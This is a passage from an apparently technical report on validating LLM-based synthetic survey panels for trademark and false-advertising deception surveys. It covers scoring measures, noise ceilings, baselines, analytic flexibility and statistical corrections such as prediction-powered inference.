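A company might also want a synthetic panel to check what its chatbot tells customers, such as whether a ticket is refundable. None of the surveys described here would show whether the panel can do this. Unlike an advertisement, which addresses everyone, a chatbot answers a customer's own question, and the answer seems to fit their situation. People may also trust the answer more or less because a machine wrote it, an effect that the models tested by Nahar and colleagues hardly showed.

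Using the same or similar models for the chatbot and the panel creates a further risk. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that a warranty covers accidental damage because its model learned this from outdated text. The panel's model may have learned the same error, so the personas would accept the statement whether or not real customers would. The simulated misperception rate could then be far too high because of the shared error.

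The validation set would need human surveys about chatbot statements. One group could read or hold a conversation containing the disputed statement, while a control group got an accurate answer to the same question. Both groups would then say what they believed about the ticket or the warranty. Some conversations should contain misleading statements that few people fall for, and the products should vary as they do in the rest of the set. These surveys would have to be new, which would let the researcher register the simulated predictions before asking anyone.

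## Scoring a simulated survey against a human one

A simulated survey may match a human one well on one measure and badly on another. Hullman and colleagues list the checks used in earlier studies. One study compared national averages and standard deviations, another compared monthly trends in consumer sentiment, and a third correlated the simulated and real effects of a message. Each could report success by its own standard. For a deception or confusion survey, the scores should cover the figures that courts and companies act on, starting with the two misperception rates and the net rate.

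### Six scores

The researcher can calculate these scores, in this order, for the surveys in the validation set. A signed error is the simulated figure minus the human one, so a positive error means the simulation overestimated how many people were misled.

| Score | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test rate | Signed error in the test group | Whether the disputed element caused the answers |
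| Control rate | Signed error in the control group | Anything the disputed element does |
| Net rate | Signed error in the difference between the groups | Equal errors in both groups |
| Subgroup gap | Signed error in the difference between, say, older and younger buyers | Equal errors for old and young |
| Answer distribution | Distance between all human and all simulated answers | Which people gave which answer |
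| Order | Which of two stimuli misleads more | How much more it misleads |

Here are three imaginary labels:

| Label | People: test | People: control | People: net | Model: test | Model: control | Model: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 10% | 25 points | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| B | 28% | 13% | 15 points | 22% | 13% | 9 points |
| C | 18% | 8% | 10 points | 24% | 8% | 16 points |

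For label A, the model's net rate matches the human one exactly, although its test and control rates are both 15 points too high. Something other than the disputed element is misleading the personas, perhaps the wording of the question. The two errors may not cancel on another label. If a label misleads 95% of people, the test rate can be at most 5 points too high, while the control rate can still be 15 points too high.

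The net-rate errors for the three labels are 0, −6 and +6, so they average zero as well. The average absolute error is 4 points, and a researcher should report both averages. The model also puts B and C in the wrong order, so a company that used it to choose between them would pick B, the more misleading label.

The distribution of answers adds information beyond the rate only when there are more possible answers than misled and not misled. In an Eveready survey, people can name the older brand, the real maker or some other company, or say they don't know. A simulation might match the 20% confusion rate and still be wrong about everyone else, by having them all name the real maker when most people have no idea who it is.

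A simulation can reproduce the overall spread of human answers without reproducing how much the disputed element changed them. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point.

### What averages hide

The noodle experiment in *Beyond Averages* shows how much the results depend on the choice of score. For each promotional offer, 52 Koreans in their twenties said how many packs they would buy. The researchers compared the models with two artificial predictors made from the human data. For every offer, one gave the human answers pooled across all offers. The other had everyone buy exactly the average number for that offer. The distance in the table is the earth mover's distance, measured in packs.

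| Predictor | Error in the average | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Correct average for everyone | 0 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |

Qwen's averages were about twice as accurate as Gemini's, but its distribution was further from the human one. No model came closer to the human distribution than the pooled human answers did. The pooled answers had an advantage because they consisted of the same answers they were scored against, and because the offers didn't change people's purchases much. On the choice of brand, the best model clearly beat the pooled answers, with an average error of 5.5 percentage points per brand compared with 18.

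When most people answer a question the same way, even a useless model can score well on it. Four models had every persona buy noodles under every offer, yet their purchase rates were off by only 4.8 points because about 95% of people also bought noodles. A model that is never misled would score just as well on a set of harmless labels.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect method would not match the human surveys exactly, because they contain sampling error. Let t be the true net rate for a label and h the rate that a survey measures, so that h = t + e, where e is the sampling error. A perfect method returns t every time. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, its correlation with the human results is

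r = σ_t / √(σ_t² + σ_e²)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the true rates across surveys and σ_e that of the sampling error. The worked example with 200 people per group had a standard error of 3.7 points. If the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points,

r = 10 / √(10² + 3.7²) ≈ 0.94.

Larger surveys raise this ceiling a little. In a false-advertising case against Under Armour, the company's expert used 300 people per group, according to *materiality survey is in* (2025). With groups of that size and the same misperception rates, the sampling error is 3.1 points and the ceiling is 0.96. The choice of surveys has a larger effect. If the validation set contains only close cases, whose true rates vary by 4 points instead of 10, the ceiling for groups of 200 falls to 0.73. A correlation of 0.7 would be close to the maximum for that set but mediocre for the first one.

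Two human surveys of the same labels would correlate at only 10² / (10² + 3.7²), or about 0.88, because both contain sampling error. A perfect method would agree with a survey better than a repeat survey would. Maier and colleagues calculated their 90% figure on a scale whose ceiling is the agreement between two halves of the human sample, so a perfect method would score above 100% on it.

Sampling error also affects the other scores. Even a perfect method would differ from the human net rates by about 3 points on average. To estimate a simulation's own error, the researcher can subtract the sampling variance from the mean squared difference between the simulated and human net rates. If the root-mean-square difference is 8.8 points and the standard error from sampling is 3.7 points, the simulation's own error is √(8.8² − 3.7²), or about 8 points. Sampling error can also change the order of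 two labels. If their true net rates are 5 points apart, the human surveys put them in the right order only 83% of the time.

The true ceiling is probably lower, since human surveys also differ for reasons other than sampling. Two surveys about PRETZEL CRISPS were 28 points apart.

### Simple rivals

An error of 8 points is hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler method would do. The simplest one predicts the average net rate of past surveys for every new label. If true rates typically differ from that average by 10 points, a simulation with a typical error of 8 points reduces the average squared error by 1 − 8²/10², or 36%. That is a modest improvement for a method that reads the whole label. Averaging only past surveys of similar products and claims would be a stronger baseline.

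A demographic model, such as the lookup table Chen and colleagues built, can also serve as a baseline. They argue that a synthetic user is worth having only if it predicts new human data better than such a model does. To predict responses to a new label, the demographic model would have to learn from surveys of older labels.

A simulated survey can also be compared with a prediction based only on wording. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with predictions based on how close survey questions are in meaning, and the language models did not always do better. A company could try something similar by using the net rate of the past advertisement whose text most resembles the new one as its prediction.

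Finally, a few survey experts can write down their guesses before anyone sees the human results. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters on Hewitt and colleagues' 70 experiments. But those forecasters weren't predicting how many people an advertisement misleads, and specialists who have run dozens of deception surveys might do better.

### The psychometric audits

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave a Lithuanian work questionnaire to 37 models, and their results are the clearest case of a simple method doing about as well as the models. Each model answered the 68 questions, playing 100 of the 263 real employees in turn. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines five comparisons, including the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions. The best model scored 0.81, while the same 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89.

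The competing method was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that uses neither a language model nor the wording of the questions. It records how often people give each answer and which answers tend to go together, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns. Using only the answers of the other 163 employees, it scored 0.82.

This result counts strongly against using a simulation to replace a survey that people have already answered, though a company that had already asked 163 people about a label would have little need for a simulation. The result is less relevant to a new advertisement, because a copula needs human answers to the same questions.

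In *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extended the test to 47 ordinary language models. The copula scored 0.824 and the best model 0.813, a difference well within the noise. They also checked whether the comparison was fair, since the copula's 163 people were among the 263 used for scoring. Against the 100 simulated employees alone, the copula averaged 0.75, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best language model reached 0.84.

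A model that scores as more human than real people suggests that the overall score is too noisy at this sample size. One of its components, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, varied a lot even between two groups of real people. The distribution of answers, the component closest to a misperception rate, gave a much clearer result. The second human sample scored 0.99 on it, and no language model scored above 0.90.

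In eight of ten product lines, the newest release had a lower overall score than its predecessor, and in five of them the drop was larger than the noise. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of all 47 models. Some of the largest drops came mainly from the noisy component of the score, so those models may not have become much worse. Even so, a company that validates a simulation on one version can't assume it will work as well on the next.

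Combining models didn't help either. In the first audit, averaging all the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because this removed the differences between respondents.

### 252 ways to run one simulation

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much the results depend on choices a researcher could reasonably make either way. The human data came from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the detail in the persona, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately.

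The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest to the human figure was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising only the temperature, to 1.5, changed the correlation to −0.18. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did badly on another, and those that ranked people more accurately tended to reproduce the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately.

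The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into two halves, the correlation in one half predicted the correlation in the other barely better than the typical set-up did. But this uncertainty can't explain why the set-ups differed from each other, since they all simulated the same people.

Cummins then reran part of a well-known 2023 study that had used GPT-3 to simulate American voters. The original simulation scored 0.72 on how well it reproduced the relationships between answers. Of the 66 new set-ups, 53 produced enough usable answers to score, and their scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could have called the method a success or a failure depending on which set-up they used.

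Choosing the set-up that best fits the human data doesn't solve the problem. Cummins tried this on half of the 85 people, and the best-fitting set-up reproduced their correlation to within 0.003 but was off by 0.381 on the other half. In the voter study, which used 500 people, the chosen set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

A calculation shows how misleading the choice can be. Say a researcher tries 20 set-ups on one label, and their net rates scatter around the true one with a standard deviation of 8 points. The smallest of 20 such errors is typically about

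1 / (20 × 2 × 0.399/8) ≈ 0.5 points

where 0.399/8 is the height of the bell curve at zero. The winner looks accurate to half a point. If its errors on different labels are unrelated, its typical error on the next label is still 8 points.

An expert who wants a high number can shift the result even further by choosing among set-ups. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, or 15 points. If a label's true net rate is 15 points, the plaintiff's expert could find a set-up that gives 30 and the defendant's expert one that gives roughly zero, and both could defend every choice they made.

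Before seeing the human results, the researcher should fix the exact model version, the prompt, the personas, the elicitation method, the rules for coding answers, the treatment of refusals, the scores and the pass marks. Cummins also recommends registering the plan in advance and publishing the results from every plausible set-up, which would let a judge see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

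Elicitation belongs on that list because the way an answer is taken from a model's output can change the score even when the output stays the same. In their October audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. Rounding the average answer of one such model, Jev 1.13, gave an overall score of 0.681, which would have placed it 27th among the 47 ordinary models. Taking its most probable answer instead gave 0.786, which would have placed it fifth.

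### Pass marks for different uses

How accurate a simulation must be depends on what happens if it is wrong. When an expert uses it to try out question wording, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and people will answer the final version anyway. For this use, the simulation should flag most questions with known faults, such as the shampoo question with four of its five options on one side, without flagging too many good ones. It doesn't need to produce accurate rates. Even this isn't guaranteed, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite research in which models reacted to changes in wording that made no difference to people.

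Deciding whether to commission a survey requires a rough net rate. One way to judge the simulation is to ask how large a human survey would be equally accurate. With rates of 29% and 8%, as in the worked example, a simulation with a typical error of 8 points is worth about

(0.29 × 0.71 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.08² ≈ 44

people per group, provided its errors don't lean in one direction. That is a small pilot study, and it can be enough. If a case needs a net rate of 15 points and the simulation gives 35, the true rate is almost certainly high enough (about 99%, assuming bell-shaped errors and no other information). If the simulation gives 18, the chance is only about 65%, and the company still needs the survey to find out.

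A simulation offered as evidence in court should be at least as accurate as the survey it replaces. For a survey with 200 people per group, that means a typical error of no more than 3.7 points in the net rate when tested on held-out surveys about similar products and claims. The simulation should also get the test and control rates right separately, and it should be accurate for the buyers who matter in the case. Pew's synthetic respondents are far from this standard, with an average error of 12 points on ordinary opinion questions.

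In April 2026, consultants at the Brattle Group made a similar distinction, recommending synthetic samples for exploration but not as evidence. Besides testing wording, Weemaes and colleagues would use them to check whether a result depends on the survey's structure, and sometimes to replace part of a pilot study. Brattle's survey business gives it a commercial interest in ending with a human survey, but the evidence so far supports its caution. The suggestion to use synthetic samples to look for group differences in hard-to-survey populations is weaker, because those are the groups for which researchers have the least human data to check the model.

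Arbel proposes a wider role for simulated consumers. Regulators could use them to check how people read a claim before paying for a survey, which by one older estimate costs the federal government $65,000. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. Companies could screen their own advertisements, and litigants who can't afford mock juries could get a rough substitute. Judges could compare their intuitions with the simulated answers. Arbel suggests the federal rule on court-appointed experts as a framework for this. The court would disclose the model, prompt and personas, and both sides could challenge them or propose alternatives.

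Arbel wants the models to assist judges rather than decide cases, and recommends checking them against real surveys when the stakes are high. Arbel also imagines a judge in the Pepsi case noting that, according to GPT-4, 68% of teenagers would take the commercial as an offer, and then giving the figure little weight. But the sizes were so far off in Arbel's own experiments that a judge has little reason to cite the percentage at all.

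Arbel's best argument is that the realistic alternative to a simulated survey is often a judge's guess, not a human survey. Researchers could test that guess as another simple baseline by having judges predict the net rates of completed surveys before the models do.

No court appears to have ruled on synthetic respondents as survey evidence. In August 2026, authors suing over AI training in a California copyright case argued that the judge should admit an expert who had used a language model for testing, according to *Authors* (Mealey's, 2026). The testing concerned whether a model had memorised books.

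The closest ruling concerns disclosure. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered a plaintiff to hand over the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents with AI. The plaintiff objected, arguing in part that the prompts didn't exist, and by early June the district court had put the order on hold. If other courts take the same approach to simulated surveys, an expert who tries 20 prompts and reports one may have to produce all 20.

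## Correcting simulated answers with human data

Researchers can use human answers to correct a simulated misperception rate in two ways. In a same-survey correction, the researcher shows the disputed label to a small sample of people and uses their answers to correct the model's answers about that label. In a cross-survey correction, the researcher uses past surveys to estimate how far off the model tends to be and adjusts the new result accordingly, without showing anyone the disputed label. The two methods differ in the data they need and, even more, in the guarantees they offer.

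### Prediction-powered inference

The usual method for a same-survey correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose a researcher shows a label to 200 randomly chosen buyers, and 29% of them are misled by it. A model then answers for personas based on those same 200 people, and 15% of the personas are misled. It also answers for personas based on 10,000 other buyers, and 16% of those are misled. PPI adds the average difference between the human and simulated answers for the 200 buyers (29 − 15 = 14 points) to the 16%, which gives an estimate of 30%.

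Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the general formula. Let y be a person's answer (1 if misled, 0 if not) and f the simulated answer for the same profile, with n people and N further personas:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The first sum runs over the further personas and the second over the people. In the example, the model's rate is only about half the true one, but this error cancels out because it is in both the 16% and the 15%. The estimate is one point above the human 29% because the 200 people happened to include slightly fewer of the kind the model predicts are easy to mislead.

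The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Simulated answers cost little, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. But if the model predicts poorly who is misled, the difference y − f in the second term varies more than the human answers do, and PPI is less precise than using the human answers alone. When the human and simulated answers have equal variance, this happens at any correlation below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, PPI with 200 people would be only as precise as a survey of 200/1.4, or about 143, people without the model.

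A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's contribution a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = (human average) + λ × (simulated average for the N personas − simulated average for the n people)

With λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model, and λ = 1 gives the basic version. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) explain in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that the best weight is the slope from regressing the human answers on the simulated ones, Cov(y, f)/Var(f), cut off at 0 and 1. If the slope lies in that range and simulated answers are unlimited, the estimate's variance is Var(y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers. The n people then give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people in an ordinary survey, a number called the effective sample size.

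The last column of the table applies this to the earlier survey with 200 people per group and rates of 29% and 8%, assuming the same correlation in both groups.

| Correlation | 200 people are worth | Margin of error for the net rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 7.3 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | 7.0 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | 6.3 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | 5.2 points |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 3.2 points |

### Why the gain is usually small

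The result of a human survey is uncertain because chance decides who is in the sample. The model can reduce this uncertainty only if its predictions identify which kinds of people are easily misled, since the large panel of personas then shows how common those people are among buyers. Giving every persona a 25% chance of being misled therefore doesn't help, even if the true rate is exactly 25%. Predictions that are 20 points too low for everybody still help a great deal if they rank people well by how likely they are to be misled.

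Current models don't rank people well. In Suchecki and Florès's test, simulated answers correlated with participants' real answers at 0.28, which would make a survey of 200 people as precise as one of 217. Even a perfect model might not do better. In the example of the food supplement that misleads 15% of younger buyers and 40% of older ones, age explains 8% of the variation. A model given each buyer's age and both exact rates, but nothing else, would also reach a correlation of only 0.28.

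Wei and Zhu tested correcting simulated answers with human data on 83 questions about health and opinions from two large American surveys, using more than three million profiles from census data for each. For average answers, the best language models raised the effective sample size by 2.6% on the health questions and 2.8% on the opinion questions. Conventional programs trained on survey answers raised it by 6.5% to 12.2%. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that PPI++ on its own reduced the squared error by 3.6% in a set of behavioural-economics questions and by 1.5% in a political survey. For 66 of the 201 questions, the best weight on the model was zero.

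Hullman and colleagues cite a somewhat larger gain from *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions.

Randomised experiments most closely resemble a survey with a control group, and results vary more in these experiments. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one setting in which using predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025), the variance fell by up to 30% with 50 participants, but in large samples the advantage over a standard statistical adjustment levelled off at 2% to 3%.

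The case for the method is stronger when a question is new. Wei and Zhu compared GPT-5 mini with a conventional program at predicting how people rate their own health. The program's correlation with the real answers was 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after 1,000, while GPT-5 mini reached about 0.44 with no training. This advantage would matter for a new label, which has no earlier answers to train on. But the profiles included age and income, which strongly affect health and probably have much less effect on whether someone misreads a label.

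*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a guide to software for combining human and simulated answers in experiments, puts the cost of a typical survey response at several dollars. A correlation of 0.3 gives the same gain as surveying 20 more people, which would cost $100 at $5 each. The method makes more sense for hard-to-find buyers, who cost more to survey.

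### Who the people have to be

PPI removes the model's bias only if the people in the survey and the profiles behind the personas come from the same population. In the simplest version, both are random samples of it. Wei and Zhu had census data for this, but there is no census of people who bought salty snacks in the past three months. A company might use its loyalty-card records instead. If those customers differ from the buyers in the survey, the model's errors no longer cancel. If this mismatch alone put the two simulated averages 10 points apart, a weight of 0.3 would move the estimate by 3 points.

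Bias in the human sample also carries over into the corrected estimate. Suppose two fifths of buyers are in a hurry, and the label misleads 40% of them but only 15% of the others, so the true rate is 25%. If hurried people are half as likely to answer the survey, the survey will show a rate of about 21%. PPI will also give about 21%, however many personas the researcher adds, unless the profiles record who is in a hurry.

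Tigre and Souto simulated a problem of this kind, in which people's willingness to respond depended on what they would have answered. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. Their method can correct for nonresponse that depends only on recorded characteristics, but it needs a list of everyone invited, including those who never replied. Many online surveys lack both a random sample and such a list because they recruit volunteers until they have filled quotas for age and sex. PPI can at best reproduce what a larger survey of similar volunteers would have found in these cases.

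The model must also not have learned from the answers of the people used to correct it. If the researcher has rewritten the prompt to fit those people's answers, or included the answers in the prompt, the correction will be too small for everyone else.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tests how to divide 1,000 human answers to a survey on calorie intake between training a model and correcting it. Bias was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training made the estimates more precise but also more biased, which makes it a bad choice for anyone who has to defend a rate in court.

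In the same study, four ways of simulating answers missed the true average by between 35% and 86% across one question about calories and two about opinions. A tuned correction using 100 human answers reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. But those 100 people would have given an unbiased estimate without any model. Adding the model improved precision by as much as surveying 1% to 14% more people would have. Without tuning, the correction reduced precision in every case.

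Correcting the overall rate can still leave the rates for individual groups wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In the calorie survey, an overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who needs the rate for older buyers has to estimate the correction from older buyers alone, and is still limited by how few of them most surveys include.

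### Choosing where to ask people

Same-survey correction may be more useful to a company testing many labels than to an expert testing one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that some questions need human answers much more than others, and they derive a rule for how many people to ask each question. If every answer costs the same and every question matters equally, that number should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the tuned correction.

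For instance, if two labels have remaining variances of 0.20 and 0.05 and the budget is 300 people, the rule assigns 200 people to the first label and 100 to the second. The squared errors then add up to 0.20/200 + 0.05/100 = 0.0015, which is 10% lower than the 0.00167 for an equal split.

The remaining variance is unknown before anyone has answered, so the researchers trained a program on past questions to predict it from their wording. Using these predictions to assign people to questions, together with PPI++, reduced the squared error by 11.4% in one dataset and 10.5% in the other, compared with dividing people equally and using no language model. Most of the gain came from changing how many people answered each question. Some of that gain would probably be possible without a language model, by assigning more people to questions on which human answers usually vary a lot.

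### Correcting a new survey with old ones

A cross-survey correction starts from the validation set. For each past survey, the researcher has the human net rate and runs the simulation to get a simulated one. A regression then estimates how the two are related:

human net rate = a + b × simulated net rate + leftover error

If a is 3 points and b is 0.6, a simulated net rate of 25 points for a new label becomes 3 + 0.6 × 25 = 18 points after correction. This removes errors that follow a pattern, such as GPT-4's overestimates of effects in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, but it can't remove errors whose direction changes from one survey to the next, like those in Arbel's experiments.

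Those errors end up in the leftover term, which sets the width of the prediction interval. If the leftover error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval extends about 16 points (1.96 × 8) in each direction. The new label's net rate could then be from 2% to 34%. A plaintiff would lose many trademark cases with a rate of 10% and win many with a rate of 25%, and both rates are well inside that range.

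Sixteen points is also the best case, because it assumes that the researcher knows a and b exactly. With m past surveys, the margin is

t × s × √[1 + 1/m + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x_j − x̄)²]

where s is the leftover error, t comes from the t-distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom, x₀ is the new simulated rate, and x̄ is the average of the past ones. For a label with an average simulated rate, the margin is about 17 points with 30 past surveys and 19 with ten. If the new simulated rate is two standard deviations from the average, ten surveys give a margin of 23 points.

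Adding personas would not narrow the interval, and adding surveys would narrow it only up to a point. Distinguishing 10% from 25% would require a leftover error below 3.8 points, about the sampling error of a human survey with 200 people per group.

A researcher could also combine the cross-survey prediction with a new human survey, weighting each by its precision. With a leftover error of 8 points and 200 people per group, the combination would be as precise as a survey of 244 per group. PPI at a correlation of 0.3 would match a survey of only 220 per group, because it discards the model's estimate of the label's overall effect, which the combination uses. But PPI stays unbiased even if the model is badly wrong about this label, whereas a prediction 20 points too high would pull the combined estimate up by about 3.6 points.

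### How many people a model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses past surveys differently. The usual margin of error shrinks as the number of personas grows, even if the model is wrong. Suppose a label misleads 25% of people and 40% of personas. With 10,000 personas, the interval runs from 39% to 41%, which excludes the true figure of 25%. With 20 personas, it runs from 19% to 61%, which includes it.

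The researchers therefore look for the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals, deliberately widened, still contain the human result for nearly all past questions. They use the same number for a new question. Dividing that number by the widening factor gives an estimate of how many randomly chosen people would be as informative as the model.

Of eight models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, where its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce how often pupils answered correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. The mathematics questions are the closer substitute for a deception survey because they have right answers that many people miss. With misperception rates of 29% and 8%, a human survey's margin of error for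 the net rate, the difference between the two, is 14 percentage points with 58 people per group and 23 with 20 per group. These comparisons are rough because a simulation's errors in the two groups may partly cancel.

The method also needs many past questions. For a target of 95%, the proven minimum coverage is roughly 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of past questions. With 30 past questions, that minimum is only 69%, although actual coverage may be much better. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) tests a related method on 35 new survey questions. At three of the coverage levels, every interval spanned the whole answer scale, so it was certain to contain the true value but would be useless to a court.

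### When the label or the model changes

Every cross-survey method assumes that the new survey resembles the old ones. Suppose the validation set contains only written claims, but the new label misleads people through a picture. If the model misses the picture's meaning, its simulated net rate is zero, which the regression above corrects to 3 points, with an interval from −13 to 19. The true net rate could be 25, and the researcher could not tell from the calculation.

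Choosing the past surveys at random solves this when there is a fixed list of scenarios. Hullman and colleagues describe a design in which researchers define all the scenarios they care about, draw a random sample, and collect human answers for it. The error they measure then applies to the rest of the list. A company with 500 draft labels could survey people about 40 of them, chosen at random, and use the regression for the other 460. Litigated labels don't come from such a list, and people sue over them because something about them is unusual.

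Updating the model can also invalidate the correction. Suppose the old model doubled every net rate, so the regression learned to halve them. If the new model correctly gave a net rate of 24 points, the regression would cut it to 12. Tigre and Souto limit each check to one type of question, model version, prompt, population and time, and a regression should be limited in the same way. The human surveys remain usable after an update, so the researcher can run the new model on all of them and fit the regression again.

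A correction that uses human answers from the same survey still works when the label or the model changes. The human respondents have seen the new label, so the model's errors in interpreting it mainly make the estimate less precise. The researcher only has to use the same model version and prompt for every persona.

### Training models on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training, on human survey answers could reduce a model's errors before any correction. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on 3,362 questions with answers from many different groups. This narrowed the gap between simulated and human answers by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data. A similar reduction would lower the leftover error from 8 points to 4.3 and the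 margin to about 8.5, but the resulting interval, 17 points wide, could still contain both 10% and 25%.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* includes models fine-tuned on the same collection of survey questions. Without correction, they missed the true averages of the two opinion questions by 45% and 33%, and average calorie intake by 181%. Across the three questions, they did worse than the same models given only a demographic persona, whose average error was 56%. The models were small, and estimating calories is very different from answering the multiple-choice questions they were trained on, but interpreting a label also differs from answering an opinion question.

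*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) finds that fine-tuned models do worse on new questions than on new countries. A new label is a new question, so it is the harder case. One could instead fine-tune on a few human answers about the label, which *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) treats as a separate task from predicting answers to unseen questions. That again requires a human survey, and some of its respondents would have to be left out of the fine-tuning so their answers could be used for the correction.

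Training directly on deception and confusion surveys would make more sense than training on opinions, but it would require far more surveys than the few usable ones in the public record.

### The case for statistical calibration

Most researchers who validate simulations use neither kind of correction. They show that a model resembles people on some tasks, then use its uncorrected answers for related tasks. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and accept it for exploration, such as deciding which study to run next. For conclusions about people, they argue for statistical calibration, which uses corrections like PPI to combine human and simulated answers under stated assumptions.

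Hullman and colleagues mainly argue that a model can be accurate on nearly every answer and still give a wrong estimate if its errors are related to what the study compares. Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right in both groups of a deception survey, but its mistakes all make people look misled in the test group and not misled in the control group. The test rate is then 5 points too high and the control rate 5 points too low, so the net rate (test minus control) is 10 points too high. They cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

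Better prompts and fine-tuning may reduce such errors, but a researcher can't confirm that the errors are gone without knowing how people answer, which would make the simulation unnecessary. PPI doesn't require an accurate model, because it uses the human sample to measure the model's error in the quantity being estimated.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds on average and in large samples, not for every survey. They also note that people answer inconsistently, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Guessing in confusion surveys probably lowers that limit further. The researchers also ask whether someone with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias would be just as satisfied using those answers alone. For a single label and 200 people per group, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the margin of error from 7.3 to 7.0 points, and an expert using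 the correction would have to explain the whole procedure to a judge.
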